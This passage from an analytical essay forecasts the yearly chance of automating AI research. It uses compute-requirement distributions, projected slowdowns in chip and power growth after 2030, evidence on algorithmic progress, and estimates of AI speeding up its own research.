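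The standard deviation matters little here only because effective compute is close to the median. If the median is 10^36 and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute is well below the median, and raising the standard deviation from 2 to 7 orders of magnitude raises the probability from 5% to 32%.

Each of these percentages assumes a particular rate of algorithmic progress, and nobody can say whether the actual rate is closer to 3x or 10x, so none of them is a forecast. The calculation also leaves out AI's help with research, which would raise the probability, and delays from regulation or missing training data, which would lower it. It applies the same rate to both medians, even though much of the evidence for the higher rates comes from benchmarks that may have little to do with a compute requirement derived from the brain.

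The two medians are also for different thresholds, and automating AI research alone might take less compute than either. Barnett's forecasts show how much the omissions can matter. With growth of 3x a year, his distribution of compute requirements gives a probability of 58%, but the probability he first published was 2%.

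## What happens to the odds when compute growth slows

Effective compute grows about 13-fold a year in the illustrative example, and many forecasters expect that pace to end around 2030. If nobody has automated AI research by then, the chance of doing so in any one year falls in proportion to the slowdown.

Let p be the share of the requirement distribution per order of magnitude (OOM) at the current level of effective compute, F the share already passed, and g the OOMs gained in a year. Then

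yearly chance ≈ p × g / (1 − F)

Dividing by 1 − F accounts for the compute that has already proved insufficient. Take the curve with a median of 10^32 FLOP and a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, with effective compute near 10^32.6. Here p is 13 percentage points per OOM and 42% of the distribution remains, so each further OOM carries a 31% chance. Growth of 1.13 OOMs a year makes that about 35% a year. If physical compute grows 1.5x a year instead of 4.5x, and algorithms improve at half their former rate, growth falls to about 0.41 OOMs and the yearly chance to about 13%. (These are rates at the start of the year. The exact figures for the following twelve months are 33% and 12%.)

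The next table applies the formula to other curves, still at 10^32.6 FLOP.

| Requirement distribution (standard deviation 3 OOMs) | Chance at 1.13 OOMs a year | Chance at 0.41 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median 10^30 | 53% | 19% |
| Median 10^32 | 35% | 13% |
| Median 10^32, with 10% on "never" | 28% | 10% |
| Median 10^36 | 9% | 3% |

The slowdown divides the yearly chance by about 2.8 in every row. This lowers it by 22 percentage points if the median is 10^32, but by only 6 if the median is 10^36.

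### Before the slowdown, or much later

Some forecasters conclude that automation will come either by about 2030 or much later. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, makes this case for AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. It argues that such AI is most likely to appear while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest, and that neither can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. The conclusion also holds only if algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, and if the probability distribution for required compute has no large peak just above the level developers reach in 2030.

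The main argument that growth can't last is about the supply of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to them. Once that share doubles, output could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks that from 2029 ASML might supply only enough machines for chip output to grow 20% a year. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 1.5x a year, compared with 3x to 5x recently. Electricity is another constraint. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of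 2026.

High revenue could loosen these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the current price. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on new capacity in five years, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue could fund several times that. But factories and power plants take years to build. There is good evidence that compute growth of 4x to 5x a year will end, but much weaker evidence that it will fall as low as 1.5x.

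The length of the delay depends on how far the requirement lies beyond the 2030 level. In the example, a requirement of 10^33.6 FLOP, 1 OOM past that level, would take about 11 months to reach at the old pace and two and a half years at 0.41 OOMs a year. A requirement of 10^36 FLOP would take 3 years at the old pace and 8 at the slower one. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* suggests delays of "possibly decades", because it projects that training compute will grow 3 to 4 times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years, without any new supply of natural text. That conclusion applies only if reinforcement learning fails to create sufficiently general new abilities and pretraining at the 2030 scale also falls short.

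The probabilities in the 80,000 Hours article fall less sharply than its argument suggests. It gives very roughly 40% to transformative AI within a few years, 30% to a slower path before 2036, and 30% to everything else, with the caveat that these figures can move by 25 percentage points from day to day. If the first scenario covers the three years to the end of 2029 and the second covers the following six, the average yearly chance falls by about a third, from 16% to 11%. The formula gives a much larger fall for growth of 0.41 OOMs a year.

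### A cut-off or a bend

The odds change less suddenly than a 2030 cut-off implies, because growth in compute slows gradually as clusters get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) points out that larger data centres take longer to build. xAI finished its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 chips in 122 days, though clusters of that size typically take one to two years. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. If a developer waits for the results from one cluster before committing to another ten times as large, compute can grow 4.6x a year with a lead time of 18 months, 2.2x with three years and 1.7x with four and a half years.

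The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* also describes a gradual slowdown. It forecasts training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028, compared with 5 gigawatts if the 2022–2026 trend continued, and fairly fast growth in training compute until 2029–2031. After that, pretraining compute would grow not much faster than the computing power a dollar buys.

The table compares three paths for the curve with a median of 10^32. In the first, effective compute keeps growing by 1.13 OOMs a year. In the second, growth drops to 0.41 OOMs at the start of 2030. In the third, it falls steadily from 1.13 to 0.41 between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032.

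| Yearly chance at the start of | No slowdown | Cut-off in 2030 | Bend from 2028 to 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2029 | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| 2030 | 35% | 13% | 22% |
| 2031 | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| 2032 | 56% | 15% | 15% |

With a bend, the yearly chance stays near 20% from 2029 to 2031 instead of halving in 2030. The chance of automation by the start of 2030 falls from 54% to 49%, because growth starts to slow two years earlier. From 2032 onward, the second and third paths have the same effective compute and odds. A bend therefore shifts some probability from the late 2020s to the early 2030s without changing the long-run forecast.

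The rise in the first column comes partly from the shape of a bell curve. As effective compute passes the median, the remaining probability shrinks faster than p does, so each further OOM looks more likely to be enough. Reserving 10% of the probability for "never" would make the first column level off at about a third in 2032 and then start to fall.

### Does algorithmic progress slow with compute?

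Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the most explicit case that it does. Let Y be METR's time horizon, C the training compute, A the efficiency of algorithms and M the compute that researchers use for experiments. They assume that Y depends only on effective compute, A × C, and that algorithms improve according to a standard model from the economics of innovation:

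dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × M^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures the return to more experiments. If M grows at a steady rate, the growth of A soon settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, then

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

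To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms but differ in compute. If ε is constant, plotting their horizons against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope in both families. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. Some of these had an inefficient balance of size and training data, and correcting for that raised the share explained to 95%. The evidence covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and most of the horizons are estimates from benchmark scores. The researchers don't consider it decisive.

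They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and models would reach one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

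The dates already look too late, because the 2029 baseline assumes that time horizons keep doubling every 7 months, while 80,000 Hours estimates that they have doubled every 4 months since 2024. Going from a horizon of 16 hours, about the length of METR's longest tasks, to one working month takes 3.4 doublings. At 4 months each, that is about 14 months, so a developer who had reached 16 hours in 2026 would reach one working month before the projected slowdown. The faster doubling is also a problem for the formula, because the rate of horizon growth rose by three-quarters without a matching speedup in training compute growth for the largest runs.

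The model also treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only acceleration, in which automated researchers speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips, so the model's forecasts are not evidence against one. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as an input, halving compute growth lowered horizon growth by about 45%, assuming OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year. But chips, staff and horizons all grew exponentially over the same years, so we can't tell from the historical trends how much each input contributed.

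### How much compute an innovation takes

Past innovations give more direct evidence of how much algorithmic research depends on growing compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (He is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett of the earlier forecasts.) For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP of the original research's experiments and the speed of the hardware. The Transformer, for instance, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training whole models.

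Among the rest, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x). That could mean that new ideas need larger experiments, or only that researchers use whatever hardware they have. Peter Barnett's other result supports the second explanation. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if experiments had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips, even if nobody had adapted by using compute more efficiently.

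If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP of experiments. A single 10^29 FLOP training run would use as much compute as the experiments for 100,000 such innovations. A slowdown also restricts developers much less than a cap on compute would, since they keep their existing chips and add more each year. So the catalogue is evidence against the idea that algorithmic progress slows in full proportion to compute growth.

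The evidence has gaps, though. Barnett counted only published experiments that worked, which leaves out failures and much of the later testing in large models. He also excluded post-training and leading companies' private research. And half of the innovations may account for less than half of the progress, since the most valuable ones may emerge only from large experiments.

The next table shows how much the answer matters. Every row uses 1.5x annual growth in physical compute and the requirement curve with a median of 10^32.

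| Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | Effective compute, OOMs a year | Yearly chance at 10^32.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3x a year | 0.65 | 20% |
| Falls to half its rate, or 1.7x | 0.41 | 13% |
| Falls in proportion to compute, to 1.3x | 0.30 | 9% |

Whitfill and colleagues' formula corresponds to the last row, while the catalogue suggests somewhere above it. The middle row is a reasonable central case. 80,000 Hours uses a different method and gets a similar pace. It estimates that two years of progress could take five to seven years if growth in both compute and the research workforce slows dramatically. At 0.41 OOMs a year, the same progress would take five and a half years.

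### A peak just past the 2030 level

The yearly chance of reaching the compute needed to automate AI research could stay the same after growth slows if enough probability lies just above the 2030 level. If growth falls from 1.13 to 0.41 orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, the chance per OOM would have to be 2.8 times as high.

Cotra's anchors nearly produce such a peak. If algorithms improve 3x a year from 2020, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 is equivalent to 10^34.1 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Her medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, is at 10^34.5. If each anchor has a standard deviation of 1 OOM, the chance per OOM rises from 12% at 10^33 to 28% at 10^34.5. The yearly chance is then 14% at 10^33 with fast growth and 11% at 10^34.5 with slow growth, so the peak makes up for most of the slowdown. But the yearly chance falls to 5% by 10^36, nearly four years later at the slow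 pace.

A forecaster with these beliefs should expect the early 2030s to be about as promising as the late 2020s. But the peak is there only if the anchors are narrow, and when effective compute reaches it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If that rate were 10x a year instead of 3x, effective compute would pass the peak well before 2030. This part of the before-or-much-later argument holds for someone with a broad distribution and no particular reason to expect a peak at that point.

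### AI's help with its own research

AI systems that speed up algorithmic research could offset the loss of new chips. *Situational Awareness* describes a scenario in which hundreds of millions of automated researchers compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, but that speed-up would come after automation, so it would not change the odds of getting there. Davidson's simulation includes a speed-up before full automation, which more than halves the time from 20% to full automation in his best-guess scenario.

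Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate with no growth in chips or staff. They multiply three responses:

- Algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research inputs, both roughly tripling each year, so the return to research is about 1.
- Capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.7.
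- Research productivity rises by some unknown percentage for each point on the index.

The product exceeds 1 if each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point currently raises it by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any speed-up. Anthropic staff have since reported a 4x speed-up, which works out to a compounded 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve.

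Feedback below the 15% threshold can still matter a good deal. If the product, s, stays constant, each OOM of progress from people and chips eventually brings another s OOMs through better AI, those bring s² more, and so on, which multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − s). Taken at face value, a speed-up of 4x gives an s of 0.56 and multiplies growth by 2.3. Growth after the slowdown would then rise from 0.41 OOMs a year to 0.94, close to the old pace, and the yearly chance would rise from 13% to 29%. If the true speed-up is 2x, s is 0.28, growth is 0.57 OOMs a year and the yearly chance is 18%.

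An s of 0.5 would double the pace of progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace, so either s is below 0.5 or the feedback is too recent to have had its full effect. The lower estimate looks more plausible for now.

Even so, the use of AI in research is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute used for coding by its own AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham and colleagues). An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, the models' choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The OpenAI figures measure how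 much AI the researchers use, which may grow much faster than the useful research that results.

Direct tests of autonomous research have been less impressive. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and AI agents have made only small contributions so far. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, mostly spent on ideas that fail. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that several observers think agents are finding only the easiest improvements.

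If so, s will fall once the easy improvements are gone. Suppose AI can improve only one of two training processes that use equal amounts of compute. Even if it cuts that process's compute to zero, total compute falls by half, a gain of 0.3 OOMs, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

Forecasters were doubtful about a large acceleration even before this evidence. In a pilot survey from August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability for this threefold acceleration was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the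 superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%. These figures are imprecise because so few people took part.

Even a small chance of such an acceleration raises the yearly odds substantially. If effective compute grew three times as fast, it would gain 3.4 OOMs in a year. Starting from 10^32.6, that would give a 78% chance of crossing the threshold within the year. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that the acceleration is under way when compute growth slows, and a 13% yearly chance of crossing otherwise, gets a combined chance of 26%. Replacing the 20% with the superforecasters' 8% gives 18%. But the acceleration may require AI that can already do most of the research, in which case a forecaster who counts it as a separate route to automation is partly assuming the result.

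In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the 15% calibration very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A forecaster who is confident that the odds will collapse after 2030 therefore needs evidence both that this link is weak and that the supply of chips will slow.
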